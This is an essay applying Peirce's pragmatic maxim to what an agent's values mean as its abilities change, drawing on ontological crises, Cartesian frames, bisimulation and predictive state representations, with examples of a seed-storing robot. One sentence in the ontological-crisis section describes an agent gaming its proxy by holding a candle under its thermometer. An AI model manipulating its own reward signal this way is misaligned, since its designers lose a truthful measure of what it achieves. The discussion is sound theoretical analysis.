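# How an agent's abilities affect what its values mean on a pragmatist account

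## Peirce's rule for meaning and the problem of changing world models

Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that began in the United States around 1870. It is based on the rule that two ideas differ in meaning only if the difference could, in some circumstances, affect what somebody does. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and scientist, published the rule in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). Philosophers now call it the pragmatic maxim.

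Peirce wrote about beliefs and scientific concepts, but agents (people, machines, anything that acts to reach a goal) also have values. If values get their meaning in the same way, then what an agent's values mean depends on what the agent could do, which changes. A person picks up a tool or learns to use an artificial limb. A computer program may become able to rewrite its own code. An agent's *repertoire* is the set of actions it can take, including sequences of them. A *gain in ability* is any addition to that set, whether by a new body part, a tool, a discovery or self-modification. The worry is that a gain in ability could make it unclear what an agent values, even though nobody has altered the values themselves.

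### Belief as a habit of action

The logic textbooks of Peirce's day recognized two grades of clearness in an idea. An idea has the first grade for someone who is familiar enough with it to recognize it, and the second for someone who can also define it in abstract terms. Peirce thought this was far too little, since a person can recite a definition without knowing what they are talking about. He added a third grade, which he derived from an account of what thinking is for.

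On that account, thinking starts with doubt and stops with belief. In Peirce's deliberately small example, a man in a horse-drawn tram opens his purse, finds a nickel and five coppers, and has to decide which to pay with. His hesitation is a doubt and his decision is a belief. The important part of the belief is the rule of action it establishes, which Peirce calls a habit. The habit need not produce any action now. Peirce had written a few months earlier, in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), that a belief puts people into a condition to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. Belief also comes in degrees. In drafts from 1872 and 1873, now collected as *Charles Peirce's Projected "Logic of 1873"*, he observes that someone who suspects an insurance company may go bust will give less for a policy than someone who is sure it will pay out.

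Beliefs that produce the same habit are therefore the same belief, however people word them. A man who affirmed that some objects lie as in one diagram but denied that they lie as in another would unknowingly contradict himself if both diagrams showed the same arrangement. In comparing two habits, Peirce counts any circumstances that "might possibly occur, no matter how improbable they may be". He concludes that no distinction of meaning consists in "anything but a possible difference of practice".

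Peirce applies the principle to the wine of the Christian sacrament. Catholics hold that the wine literally becomes blood while keeping every sensible quality of wine, whereas Protestants generally take the blood to be figurative. Peirce argues that a belief about wine can only be that some stuff is wine, or that wine has certain properties. To hold such a belief is to be ready to act toward the stuff as those properties warrant. Something perceived prompts the action, which aims at a result the senses can detect. So all anyone can mean by "wine" is something with certain effects on the senses, and to talk of blood with all the sensible characters of wine is "senseless jargon". Peirce concludes that if the two churches agree about all the sensible effects, in this life and the next, they only imagine that they disagree.

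Catholics kneel before the consecrated wine and many Protestants do not, which looks very much like a difference in practice. Peirce declines to discuss this obvious objection. His argument withstands it only because he assumes that every purpose of action is to produce a perceptible result, so conduct without such a purpose doesn't count. That assumption is tolerable for beliefs about wine but much more doubtful for values, because people quite often care about having the genuine article instead of a perfect copy, and treat the two differently even when they expect them to look and taste the same.

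The maxim itself is a recipe. To get clear about an idea, list the effects its object could conceivably have that could bear on practice; the idea of those effects is the whole of the idea. Albert Atkin, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, shows what such a list looks like for vinegar. One entry would be: if I dip litmus paper into it, the paper will turn red. The first half of that sentence describes an action, and an agent that has no litmus paper, or no hands, can't perform it. Desires come in too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) gives the case of someone who wants to break a window by throwing something through it, and who therefore needs an object that is hard and not soft. (The same entry cautions that the maxim is a tool for clarifying meaning, and that Peirce's full theory of meaning lies in his work on signs. Anyone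 who treats the maxim as the last word on what a value means is asking more of it than he did.)

### The diamond in the cotton and the stone on the sea floor

According to Peirce, calling a thing hard means that many other substances will not scratch it. This raises the question of whether a diamond was hard if it formed inside a cushion of soft cotton and stayed there until it burned up, without anyone ever touching it.

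His answer in 1878 is that it would not be false to call it soft. One could even say that all hard bodies are soft until something presses on them, and that they harden as the pressure grows. This would be a very awkward way to talk, but it would get no fact wrong. In his view, what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is a matter of how people arrange their language. (He later took this back, for reasons that belong with the idealized versions of his rule.)

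At first sight, this conflicts with Peirce's willingness to consider improbable circumstances, since somebody might have opened the cushion and tested the diamond. Atkin's account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly explains the conflict. In the 1870s Peirce took "possible" to mean roughly "not known to be false". A test is therefore possible while the diamond lies in its cushion, because nobody knows that no test will happen. It stops being possible once the diamond has burned and everybody knows that it will never be tested.

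The second case comes near the end of the paper. Peirce imagines an objector who asks why he bothers with gems that lie unseen in the ocean, when his own principle gives meaning only to practical distinctions. He concedes that it makes very little difference whether a stone on the sea floor, in complete darkness, is brilliant. He then corrects this to say that it *probably* makes no difference, "remembering always that that stone may be ...".

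The correction is easy to overlook, but it already makes the meaning of "that stone is brilliant" depend on an ability. Somebody must have a line or a dredge that reaches the sea floor to bring the stone up. For people with no such equipment and no prospect of any, the stone's brilliance is in the same position as the hardness of the burned diamond, but people with a dredge might bet on it or mount an expedition over it. The stone is the same in both cases, and only what the people can do differs.

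It is unclear whose ability counts, and at what time, because "may be fished up tomorrow" has two readings. On the first, people can already raise the stone today and may get around to it tomorrow, so their abilities stay fixed and only the circumstances vary. On the second, nobody can raise it today, but somebody may build the right dredge overnight, so abilities vary too. Peirce tells the reader to consider all possible circumstances when comparing habits, but he doesn't say whether to vary abilities or hold them fixed.

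Peirce did consider that our powers of investigation might grow. A few paragraphs before he discusses the stone, he asks who would have said, only a few years earlier, that people could ever know what the stars are made of, and who can guess what ten thousand more years of science would bring. He also imagines that humanity dies out and another race arises with its own faculties for investigation, which would eventually reach the same true opinion. But these passages are about truth. Peirce claims that enough investigation would settle any question "which has any clear meaning", so the question must already mean something for the claim to apply. He does not say whether a new instrument can give meaning to a distinction that had none before, or whether the distinction had meaning all along because the instrument would later be invented.

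Before anyone had a spectroscope, "there is sodium in that star" surely meant something different from "there is no sodium in that star." If so, nobody alive at the time could carry out the practice that gave the two sentences their different meanings.

Counting every ability that anyone might ever gain, however, threatens to make the rule useless. If some instrument of the distant future could tell the blood from the wine, the churches had a real disagreement after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* describes his view as tying a conception to possible observations "under specifiable conditions", which leaves open who must be able to bring those conditions about. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Atkin thinks that every version of the maxim struggles to avoid both ruling out too much and letting in too much. Which way a version errs depends partly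 on how far it lets the agent's abilities vary.

### From beliefs to values

Applying the rule to values goes beyond Peirce. He did write in *The Fixation of Belief* that beliefs "guide our desires and shape our actions", but by Atkin's account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought his pragmatism had little to offer practical ethics. The extension is small, though, because a value, like a belief, can go unused for years and still exist as a readiness to act. To value X over Y is to be disposed to act differently where the difference between them matters: to take X when both are on offer, give something up to exchange Y for X, and go to some trouble to stop X from turning into Y. How strongly someone holds the value shows in how much they will give up for it, just as confidence in the insurance company showed in the price of the policy.

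Suppose a collector prefers brilliant stones to dull ones, and one of each lies on a part of the sea floor she cannot reach. She says she would rather have the brilliant one. Given her present abilities, the remark makes no difference to anything she can do about the two stones. Then she acquires a dredge, and her preference gives her a reason to raise the brilliant one first. The dredge let her act on a preference she already had. It would be strange to call the preference new, since she knew what brilliance was from the stones in her cabinet.

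A harder case is that of a Roman plumber who wanted good lead for his pipes. Lead from different mines contains slightly different proportions of isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass), and archaeologists now use those proportions to work out where Roman lead came from. Once the metal was in his workshop, these differences could not affect the result of anything the plumber was able to do with it. It is unclear whether he valued one mixture over the other, valued both equally, or had a value that did not extend to the difference. If he had gained the means to sort lead by isotope, he probably would not have cared about the difference. But we can imagine a distinction that someone could not be indifferent to, and on which their past conduct gives no guidance.

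### Utility functions and ontological crises

Researchers who study machine decision-making usually represent an agent's values as a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each outcome, for how much the agent values it. An *outcome* is what follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The function's list of states comes from the agent's *world model* (also called its *ontology*), which describes the possible states of the world and how actions change them.

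Levine's (2026) survey *Math for AI safety* gives the usual formal version. It has a finite set of states *Z*, a finite set of actions *A*, and a transition rule *T*(*z′* | *z*, *a*), which is the probability the agent assigns to the world moving to state *z′* if it takes action *a* in state *z*. The agent follows the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Values and world model are separate parts, and either can be at fault. In Levine's example, a pizza drone sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, even though nothing is wrong with its goal.

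The numbers come from choices, which should please a pragmatist. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine states, concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each of a finite set of outcomes. Suppose an agent's preferences meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never run in a circle. Small changes in probability never cause abrupt reversals. And mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. Then there is a utility function *u* such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when

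Σ *L*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*) ≥ Σ *M*(*ω*)*u*(*ω*),

where the sums run over all outcomes *ω*. The function is unique except that one may replace *u* by *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Doubling every utility and adding three, for instance, changes none of the agent's choices. Under Peirce's rule this is as it should be: *u* and 2*u* + 3 are two diagrams of one arrangement, and an agent that "switched" from one to the other would have the same values as before.

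The theorem's first condition requires an agent to be able to compare any two lotteries, including lotteries it could never bring about. Peirce's rule requires a pragmatist to say what such preferences consist in, whereas a mathematician can simply assume them.

Levine keeps the world model fixed and lets only the agent's beliefs about which state it is in change. Levine notes that this is somewhat unrealistic, since real agents also revise their models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, examines what happens to the utility function when they do.

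De Blanc's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The programmers state the goal in terms of atoms, so that utility depends on temperature, and temperature depends on how the atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a better world model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. When the agent tries to evaluate a state, its utility function needs an input that the state doesn't contain. The agent's knowledge has improved, but de Blanc points out that it can't plan toward its goal until it has somehow restated that goal.

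An agent has an *ontological crisis* when its utility function is not well defined in its new world model. People can have them too. The reference page *Ontological crisis* on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives built on that faith have become obsolete, or even nonsensical.

One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs alone. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy, which it may learn to manipulate. For example, an agent that cares only about its thermometer reading can hold a candle under the thermometer. Peirce's sensible effects include what would happen if somebody brought a second thermometer, so he is not recommending this solution, though he may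 seem to be. The solution also works only because, as de Blanc observes, the set of possible input sequences does not change, which is true only until somebody gives the agent a new sensor.

De Blanc also assumes that the agent's possible actions stay the same when its model changes. In his formal models, an agent has *m* possible actions, *s* possible observations and *n* states. Each model consists of *m* tables, one for each action, giving the probabilities of moving from any state to any other, and one more table giving the probability of each observation in each state. He takes the lists of actions and observations to be "fixed properties of our agent's embodiment" and does not consider models in which they differ. His method for translating a utility function depends on this assumption because it pairs up states of the old and new models partly by checking that each action has matching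 effects in both, which requires both models to have the same actions. At the end of the paper, he leaves it to others to work out what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. Levine, writing fifteen years later, also uses a fixed set of actions.

In this scheme, a new action adds one more table and leaves the *n* states and their utilities unchanged. Peirce's rule gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. If two states differ only when some possible action would turn out differently in them, then the number of states depends on which actions are possible. A new action might reveal that what the model treated as one state was really two, with a single utility assigned to both.

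The first question is whether a gain in ability causes an ontological crisis by itself, without a new theory of physics or a loss of faith, or is only a new fact for the agent to take into account. The second is whose actions should determine what a value means. Answering this requires a *reference repertoire*, a set of actions chosen as the standard. It could be what the agent can do now, what some idealized agent could do, or, for a machine that got its goals from people, what those people can do.

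## Working out which differences an agent's actions can mark

Answering both questions requires working out which differences a given repertoire of actions can mark. This can be done with a table that has a column for each possible state of the world and a row for each action. Each cell gives the outcome of taking that action in that state. An action marks the difference between two states when its row has different entries in their columns. If two columns are identical, no action in the repertoire marks the difference between those states, and they belong to one class.

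### A robot that looks after seeds

Suppose a robot's job is to keep stored seeds "good". Its world model allows three states for a jar of seeds, and the robot can only look at a jar or weigh it.

| | Live seeds | Dead seeds that look sound | Mouldy seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | sound | sound | mould |
| Weigh | 40 g | 40 g | 45 g |

The columns for live seeds and for dead seeds that look sound are identical, so those two states form one class, and mouldy seeds form another. The robot's utility function gives 10 to the sound-looking class and 0 to the mouldy one. On Peirce's rule, "good" means only "looks sound and weighs 40 g" to this robot. Its builders probably had in mind seeds that would sprout, but nothing the robot can do would turn out differently if the sound-looking seeds were dead.

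Let *a* · *s* be the outcome of action *a* in state *s*. Then *s* ~ *t* exactly when *a* · *s* = *a* · *t* for every action *a* in the repertoire. Every state is related to itself, if *s* ~ *t* then *t* ~ *s*, and if *s* ~ *t* and *t* ~ *u* then *s* ~ *u*. So ~ is an equivalence relation, and each state falls into exactly one class.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, develop a general theory of such tables. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the possible world resulting from each act in each state. The theory allows duplicate columns to be deleted, leaving one of each. Duplicate rows can be deleted too, since acts that lead to the same results in every state are a single act as far as the agent is concerned. The
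 remaining table is the frame's *biextensional collapse*, and two tables with the same collapse describe the same situation. Collapsing the seed table removes one column and leaves both rows. Garrabrant and colleagues use the operation to remove detail that makes no difference to a decision, and it becomes a theory of what the agent means only when combined with Peirce's rule.

Some economists go further and construct the states from the acts. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, define a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every feasible act. With two acts and two possible consequences, *x* and *y*, there are four states: both acts lead to *x*, both lead to *y*, or one leads to each, in either order. The robot's two actions each have two possible results, so they also yield four states. The robot thinks two of these are possible (sound and 40 g, mould and 45 g)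 and rules out the rest, such as a mouldy jar that weighs 40 g. But it can't represent live seeds and dead seeds as separate states, because states with the same column are one state by definition. Karni and Vierø want to model how people become aware of new possibilities and aren't arguing for pragmatism, but a strict pragmatist could adopt their definition unchanged.

### Why single actions are not enough

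Looking at the seeds and weighing them leave them unchanged, so repeating either action reveals nothing new. Many other actions change the state they act on, and a difference between states can then stay hidden until the second or third action. For example, a drinks machine that gives a can for every third coin may be holding zero, one or two coins toward the next can. The only action is to insert a coin, which produces a can if the machine is holding two coins and nothing otherwise. Judged by a single coin, the states with zero coins and one coin are therefore in the same class. Inserting two coins in a row distinguishes them, because the second coin produces a can only if the machine started with one.

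This is why the repertoire has to include sequences, though they don't all have to be written out. A simpler procedure starts by grouping together the states that no single action distinguishes. It then divides any class in which some action takes two members to different classes, and repeats this until no class needs dividing. For example, the empty machine and the one-coin machine start in the same class. A coin takes the empty machine to the one-coin state, which is in that class, but takes the one-coin machine to the two-coin state, which isn't, so the procedure divides the class. With *n* states and no element of chance, *n* − 1 rounds are always enough, because each useful round adds at least one class and there can't be more than *n*.

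Where chance comes in, the corresponding idea is *bisimulation*. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) contains the standard definition, which concerns an agent that receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and then moves to state *u* with probability *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*). An equivalence relation ~ is a bisimulation if, whenever *s* ~ *t*, two conditions hold for every action *a*:

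*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*t*, *a*), and

Σ *P*(*u* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*u* | *t*, *a*) for every class *C*,

where the sums run over the states *u* in *C*. So each action must bring the same reward in both states and the same chance of ending up in each class. The definition refers to the very classes it is supposed to pick out, but this does no harm: one takes the coarsest grouping that meets the conditions.

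Using bisimulation to find out what a value means is circular if the comparison includes rewards. If a designer assigns a reward of 10 to live seeds and 0 to dead ones, the rewards alone put the two states in different classes, because the designer has already valued them differently. To avoid this, the comparison has to use what the agent perceives in place of the reward.

*Predictive state representations* start from perceptions. In *Predictive State Representations*, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) define a *test* as a sequence of actions together with the observations that might follow them, such as "insert a coin, get nothing, insert a coin, get a can". The prediction for a test is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. One can arrange the predictions in a table with a row for every possible history and a column for every test. The table's rank is the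 smallest number *k* of columns from which one can compute all the others as weighted sums. The tests at the head of *k* such columns are the *core tests*, and the state of the system is the list of predictions for them.

The robot's world model has three states, but its table of tests has rank 2, because every test has the same probability whether the seeds are live or dead. Its core tests could be "look and see sound seeds" and "look and see mould". Singh and colleagues prove that a system never needs more core tests than a model of it has hidden states. It may need far fewer. They cite a system of rank 3 that no model of the usual kind with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) gives the key idea, which is that anyone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything there is to know about the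 system's state. Researchers who wanted better predictions thus reached an idea very close to Peirce's maxim.

Bisimulation and tests sometimes give different classes. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an example equivalent to two machines that each toss a coin and show it on Wednesday. One tosses its coin on Monday and keeps it covered until Wednesday, and the other tosses its coin on Tuesday. Every sequence of observations has the same probability with either machine, but bisimulation separates them because on Monday night only the first machine's coin has landed. Castro and colleagues also show that for an agent with only its observations to go on, a suitable form of bisimulation, applied to the agent's beliefs, gives exactly the same classes as tests. A pragmatist should prefer the tests, because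 the day of the toss makes no difference to what anyone can do unless somebody can lift the cover.

The table lists what every action would do in a given state, but an agent that has taken one action usually can't go back and try another. Suppose a chemist has a single drop of a liquid that is A, B or C. Acid would distinguish A from the other two, a flame would distinguish C from the other two, and either test uses up the drop. Some test separates each pair of liquids, so there are three classes, yet if the drop is B she will never find out. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* restates a theorem by Edward Moore, a pioneer of automata theory, which shows that there is a machine with this property. For any two of its states, some experiment can distinguish them, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. So two states can differ in meaning for an agent that has no reliable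 way to learn which of them it is in.

### Revealing a state and choosing one

The robot is supposed to *keep* seeds good, but with a camera and a scale it can only find out what condition they are in. An agent can mark a difference between states by revealing which one holds or by choosing which one comes about.

Garrabrant (2020), in a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*, makes both notions exact. An agent *controls* a property of the world if it has one option that ensures the property holds and another that ensures it doesn't. It *observes* a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. This means that for any two of its options, it has an option that works like the first where the property holds and like the second where it doesn't. Someone who must decide whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather has two options. She controls whether she carries the umbrella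 but does not observe the rain. Someone who sees the sky first can also choose to carry it only if it rains, or only if it doesn't, so she does observe the rain. These conditional options are very close to what Peirce meant by a habit. He writes that what a habit is "depends on when and how it causes us to act", and in this example the rain is the when and the umbrella is the how.

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same property, unless the environment has no states. An agent that could do both could adopt the policy of making the property false wherever it is true and true wherever it is false, which is impossible. What an agent observes must therefore be settled regardless of what it does. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the two extremes. A powerless bystander with a single option observes everything and controls nothing, though he "observes"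 only in a thin sense, because he has no choice that could depend on what he observes. An agent that picks the whole state of the world by itself controls everything and observes nothing. The bystander's table is a single row of different entries, and the all-powerful agent's is a single column. Comparing columns therefore finds the differences an agent can reveal, while comparing rows finds the ones it can choose.

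A different robot, working in a seed store, could also have one of the two abilities without the other. Suppose it has a camera, a scale, and a lamp whose radiation kills seeds without changing how they look or what they weigh. The robot can kill live seeds or leave them alive, but it can never check whether the seeds in a given jar are alive. If the table records only what the robot perceives, the lamp's row has the same entry for live and dead seeds, so the two states stay in one class.

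The maxim, as Peirce argues for it, requires revealing. His premise is that every purpose of action is to produce some sensible result, and the lamp produces none that the robot can sense. But his conclusion, that differences of meaning lie in possible differences of practice, goes beyond this premise. Suppose the lamp comes on every night unless the robot uses power to stop it. A robot that values live seeds at 10 and dead seeds at 0 will use the power, and one that values both at 10 won't. The two robots surely differ in practice, since anyone watching the store could tell them apart, though neither will ever perceive any difference in the seeds.

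So the maxim with its premise requires revealing, while the conclusion by itself requires only choosing. This difference matters little for beliefs about what is in a jar, but much more for values, because preferring live seeds to dead ones is largely a readiness to bring about the one and prevent the other. Revealing alone also has a weakness, because the bystander acts the same way in rain and sunshine, so strictly speaking none of his practices differ. Peirce could reply that the bystander would act differently if he had more options, but this appeals to abilities he lacks.

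These complications don't arise for the robot with only a camera and a scale. It can neither find out whether sound-looking seeds are alive nor choose whether they are, so it has two classes on either reading.

### How fine, how long and how exact

Two people can apply the procedure to the same agent and get different classes, because the table depends on decisions that Peirce's rule does not obviously settle.

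One decision is how finely to describe outcomes. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a person chooses whether to ask for chocolate in one of four possible situations: only oranges are available, only apples are, oranges and chocolate are, or apples and chocolate are. If the table records which snack the person gets, all four columns differ. If it records only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the columns fall into two classes, with chocolate and without. This simplification is sensible for someone making a decision, but nobody could use the simplified table to discover what the person values, because the person's enjoyment has already determined which differences appear in it.

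A modeller can just as easily describe outcomes too finely. The entries in a Cartesian frame are whole possible worlds, so the modeller can write "40 g of live seeds" in one cell and "40 g of dead seeds" in the next. The columns now differ, but only because the modeller has copied the state into the outcome. Admitting only what the robot registers prevents this, but the modeller must still decide how finely to divide what it registers. If the entry for looking is every pixel of the camera's image, almost every jar will be in a class of its own. If the scale reads to the nearest 100 g, weighing marks no difference. A reasonable rule, suggested by Peirce's account of habits, is to count two outcomes as different if the agent could respond to them differently.

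One must also decide how long the sequences of actions may be. If a drinks machine gives a can for every hundredth coin, it takes ninety-nine coins to tell an empty machine from one that holds a single coin. Someone with only ten coins cannot tell apart the ninety states from no coins to eighty-nine, so for that person they form one class. No fixed limit works for every system. Peirce was willing to count any circumstances that might possibly occur, which suggests setting no limit, but an agent is hardly able to perform a sequence that it could not live long enough to finish.

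Small differences in probability cause the most trouble. Bisimulation requires probabilities to match exactly, and as *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out, slight changes in the numbers can then produce vastly different classes. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.5000 and one with probability 0.5001 are in different classes, and a small correction to either figure could put them in the same class. Ignoring differences below some threshold doesn't solve the problem, because matching is then no longer an equivalence relation and so doesn't sort states into classes. With a threshold of 0.05, a coin with probability 0.50 matches one with 0.54, which matches one with 0.58, but the first and third don't match. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) instead offers a measure of distance between states, which allows two states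 to be nearly alike.

Small differences also build up over long sequences. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) gives a bound on how fast they do. If two states match at every step to within a probability of ε, the probability of any given set of results over *k* steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. With ε = 0.01 and a hundred steps, this allows a gap of about 0.63. Anyone who ignores small differences therefore also needs to limit the length of the sequences. A strict pragmatist might refuse to ignore small differences, since even a tiny difference in probability can change the price at which someone would take a bet. But the meaning of a value could then depend on the tenth decimal place of a probability.

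### Differences that no action marks

The seed table has three columns because the robot's world model has three states. The robot therefore represents the difference between live and dead seeds, even though none of its actions marks that difference. This looks like a counterexample to Peirce's rule, because it seems that the robot's values can depend on a difference its model can represent.

A pragmatist will answer that the model has two labels for one state. One utility function might give live seeds 10 and dead ones 0, while another gives both 10. A robot that can only look and weigh will behave the same way with either function. The two functions are therefore the same values, for the same reason that *u* and 2*u* + 3 are.

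This position is attractive in some cases. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, shows that for any partly hidden environment involving chance, and any finite number of turns, there is a deterministic environment that an agent could not tell apart from it through any actions and observations. For example, mould might strike jars at random, or each jar's fate might be fixed from the start but unknown to the robot. Few people would insist that the robot must prefer one of these worlds to the other.

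A realist, who thinks that facts about the world do not depend on what anyone can find out or do, will say that the seeds are different. One jar would grow into a field of plants and the other would rot in the ground, whatever equipment the robot happens to have. A model with three states describes the jars correctly and a model with two leaves something out. The realist can grant that core tests predict everything the robot will ever perceive, because prediction isn't the only use of a model. The extra state may help to explain what happened to a batch, and it gives the robot somewhere to put the result if it ever acquires a test for life. On this view the two utility functions are different values that have had no occasion to show themselves. (The realist can also point to values about things that nobody can affect, which are harder for the pragmatist than a jar of seeds.)

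The realist seems to be right about the seeds, but it is less clear that this settles what the robot values. If a programmer opened the robot's memory and found the number 10 beside the label "live" and 0 beside the label "dead", this would show that it prefers living seeds only if "live" stands for living seeds. If someone swapped the two labels throughout the world model and left the numbers where they are, the robot would go on looking and weighing exactly as before, and nothing it perceived or did would show that "live" now stood for dead seeds. So something outside the robot's repertoire must make the label stand for living seeds. The realist's best candidate is the builders, who used the word for seeds that would grow. They could do this because people can plant a seed and see whether it comes up.

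## Recalculating when actions are added, lost or replaced

The robot in the seed store can only look at seeds and weigh them, so live seeds and dead seeds that look sound form one class. If its builders give it a new action, that class may split, but the class can't merge with the class of mouldy seeds, because gaining an ability never merges two classes.

The proof takes two lines. Let *R* be the old repertoire, and let *R*⁺ be a larger one that contains all of *R*.

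If *s* ~ *t* under *R*⁺, then *a* · *s* = *a* · *t* for every action *a* in *R*⁺.

Every action in *R* is also in *R*⁺, so *a* · *s* = *a* · *t* for every *a* in *R*, and therefore *s* ~ *t* under *R*.

If two states share a class after an agent gains actions, they must have shared one before, so each new class lies inside an old one. The same argument with the two repertoires swapped shows that losing actions can merge classes but never split them. Since a repertoire includes sequences of actions, adding or losing an action also adds or removes every sequence that contains it.

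Losing an action doesn't always merge classes. If the robot's scale breaks, it can still separate mouldy seeds from the rest by looking, and if its camera breaks, it can still do so by weighing. All the jars fall into a single class only if both break.

Replacing an action adds one and removes another, so it can both split and merge classes. Suppose the builders remove the camera and the scale and install a gas sensor. Live seeds and mould both give off a little carbon dioxide, so the sensor reads "gas" for live and mouldy seeds and "no gas" for dead ones. The robot can now separate live seeds from dead ones, but it can no longer separate live seeds from mouldy ones. It still has two classes, so counting them would not reveal the change.

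The proof assumes that the old actions still work as before. If a new arm hangs in front of the camera, adding it also replaces the robot's old way of looking with a worse one. A more precise scale doesn't cause this problem, because the robot can round the reading to match the old scale.

Oddly, Garrabrant's notion of observing doesn't follow this pattern. It requires a conditional option for every pair of options, so an agent with more options has more pairs to cover. If the powerless bystander gets an umbrella but no view of the sky, he no longer counts as observing the rain, even though the columns of his table are all still different.

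### Soaking the seeds

Suppose the builders leave the camera and scale in place and teach the robot to soak a few seeds from each jar.

| | Live seeds | Dead seeds that look sound | Mouldy seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | sound | sound | mould |
| Weigh | 40 g | 40 g | 45 g |
| Soak | wet | wet | wet |
| Soak, wait a few days, look | roots | no roots | mould |

Soaking and then looking separates live seeds from dead ones, so the robot now has three classes. The new action's own row doesn't show this difference, because soaking by itself gives "wet" in every state.

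The procedure that builds classes round by round handles this without listing every sequence. After soaking, live seeds are in a state where looking shows roots, and dead seeds are in a state where it doesn't. Those two states are in different classes, so the procedure splits the class that live and dead seeds shared. It requires information about which states the new action leads to, as well as what the robot perceives when taking it.

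The robot's utility function assigned 10 to a class that has now split into two. The table can't determine how much the robot should value each new class, which is a separate problem.

### Robots that work out their own classes

A real robot has to discover the entries in its table by trying things. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for robots with ready-made skills such as stacking or pouring. The system describes the world with *predicates*, yes-or-no descriptions such as "the robot is holding the teapot", and starts with none. It tries sequences of skills and records which attempts succeed.

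The system looks for a new predicate when its existing ones can't explain what happened. One trigger is a pair of attempts at the same skill, of which one succeeded and the other failed although the robot's model predicted success for both. The other is a success and a failure that appear to have had the same effects. In either case the system asks a large pretrained AI model to suggest a predicate that separates the two attempts, and it keeps the suggestion only if this improves predictions over everything the robot has recorded. So the robot draws a distinction when an action has turned out differently in two situations that it had been treating as one, which is very close to Peirce's rule. (It also has to be able to tell success from failure, which the designers take for granted.)

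Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, argues more strongly that an agent's skills determine how it should represent the world, and that adding high-level skills "must result in a new representation". His example is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It begins with five skills, including one that closes the gripper loosely around the apple and one that then grips it. The robot detects that the second always follows the first, and replaces both with a single skill, "grab apple". It no longer needs to represent the apple as loosely enclosed but not yet gripped, so it has fewer states to plan with. Later it replaces all its skills with one that moves the apple to the other box, and then it only needs to represent whether the apple is in box 1 or box 2.

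This doesn't contradict the proof that gaining an ability never merges states, because the robot gets the smaller list by dropping the old skills from its planning. If it had kept them and added "grab apple" as a shortcut, it would have preserved every old distinction. The shortcut wouldn't have split any states either, because its result in each state is the same as that of the two steps it stands for. The robot might well want a new name for the set of states in which the shortcut works, but this new representation needn't add a distinction, because the robot could already have identified that set by checking where the two steps work.

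### Growing awareness

The robots have to learn which states there are, and they need to know how likely each one is. Economists have a theory of how an agent's probabilities should change when its list of states grows. In Karni and Vierø's version, each state assigns a consequence to every feasible act, so *m* acts and *n* consequences give *n*^*m* states.

Suppose a patient knows of two medicines, each of which will either cure her or fail. There are four states: both would cure her, only the first would, only the second would, or neither would. If she then hears of a third medicine, there are 2³ = 8 states. The old state "both would cure her" is now an *event*, meaning a set of states, with two members, one in which the third medicine would also cure her and one in which it would fail. The other three old states divide in the same way.

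A new consequence, unlike a new act, adds states without dividing the old ones. Suppose that instead of hearing about a third medicine, the patient learns that either of the first two might make her deaf. Two acts and three consequences give 3² = 9 states, which are the four old states and five new ones. Karni and Vierø's historical example of a new act is the nuclear chain reaction that Enrico Fermi produced in 1942, which was a new way of producing electricity and explosions, both already familiar. Their example of a new consequence is Columbus reaching a continent that he could not have listed among the possible outcomes of his voyage.

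The difference matters for values because Karni and Vierø attach utility to consequences. An agent can keep the same utility function when a new act is added, but when a new consequence is added it must assign that consequence a utility alongside the old ones. Karni and Vierø assume, rather than prove, that the old utilities don't change. Their axiom is that an agent's ranking of lotteries over familiar consequences doesn't depend on which acts are available.

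This seems fair enough for the patient, but it is harder to accept for the robot, because "sound" was one of its consequences and the soaking test shows that a sound-looking jar can be either of two things. Soaking and then looking is a new act that also brings new consequences, "roots" and "no roots", so the robot's list of states grows in both ways at once. Karni and Vierø have no case in which a familiar consequence divides into two.

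### Reverse Bayesianism and what it leaves open

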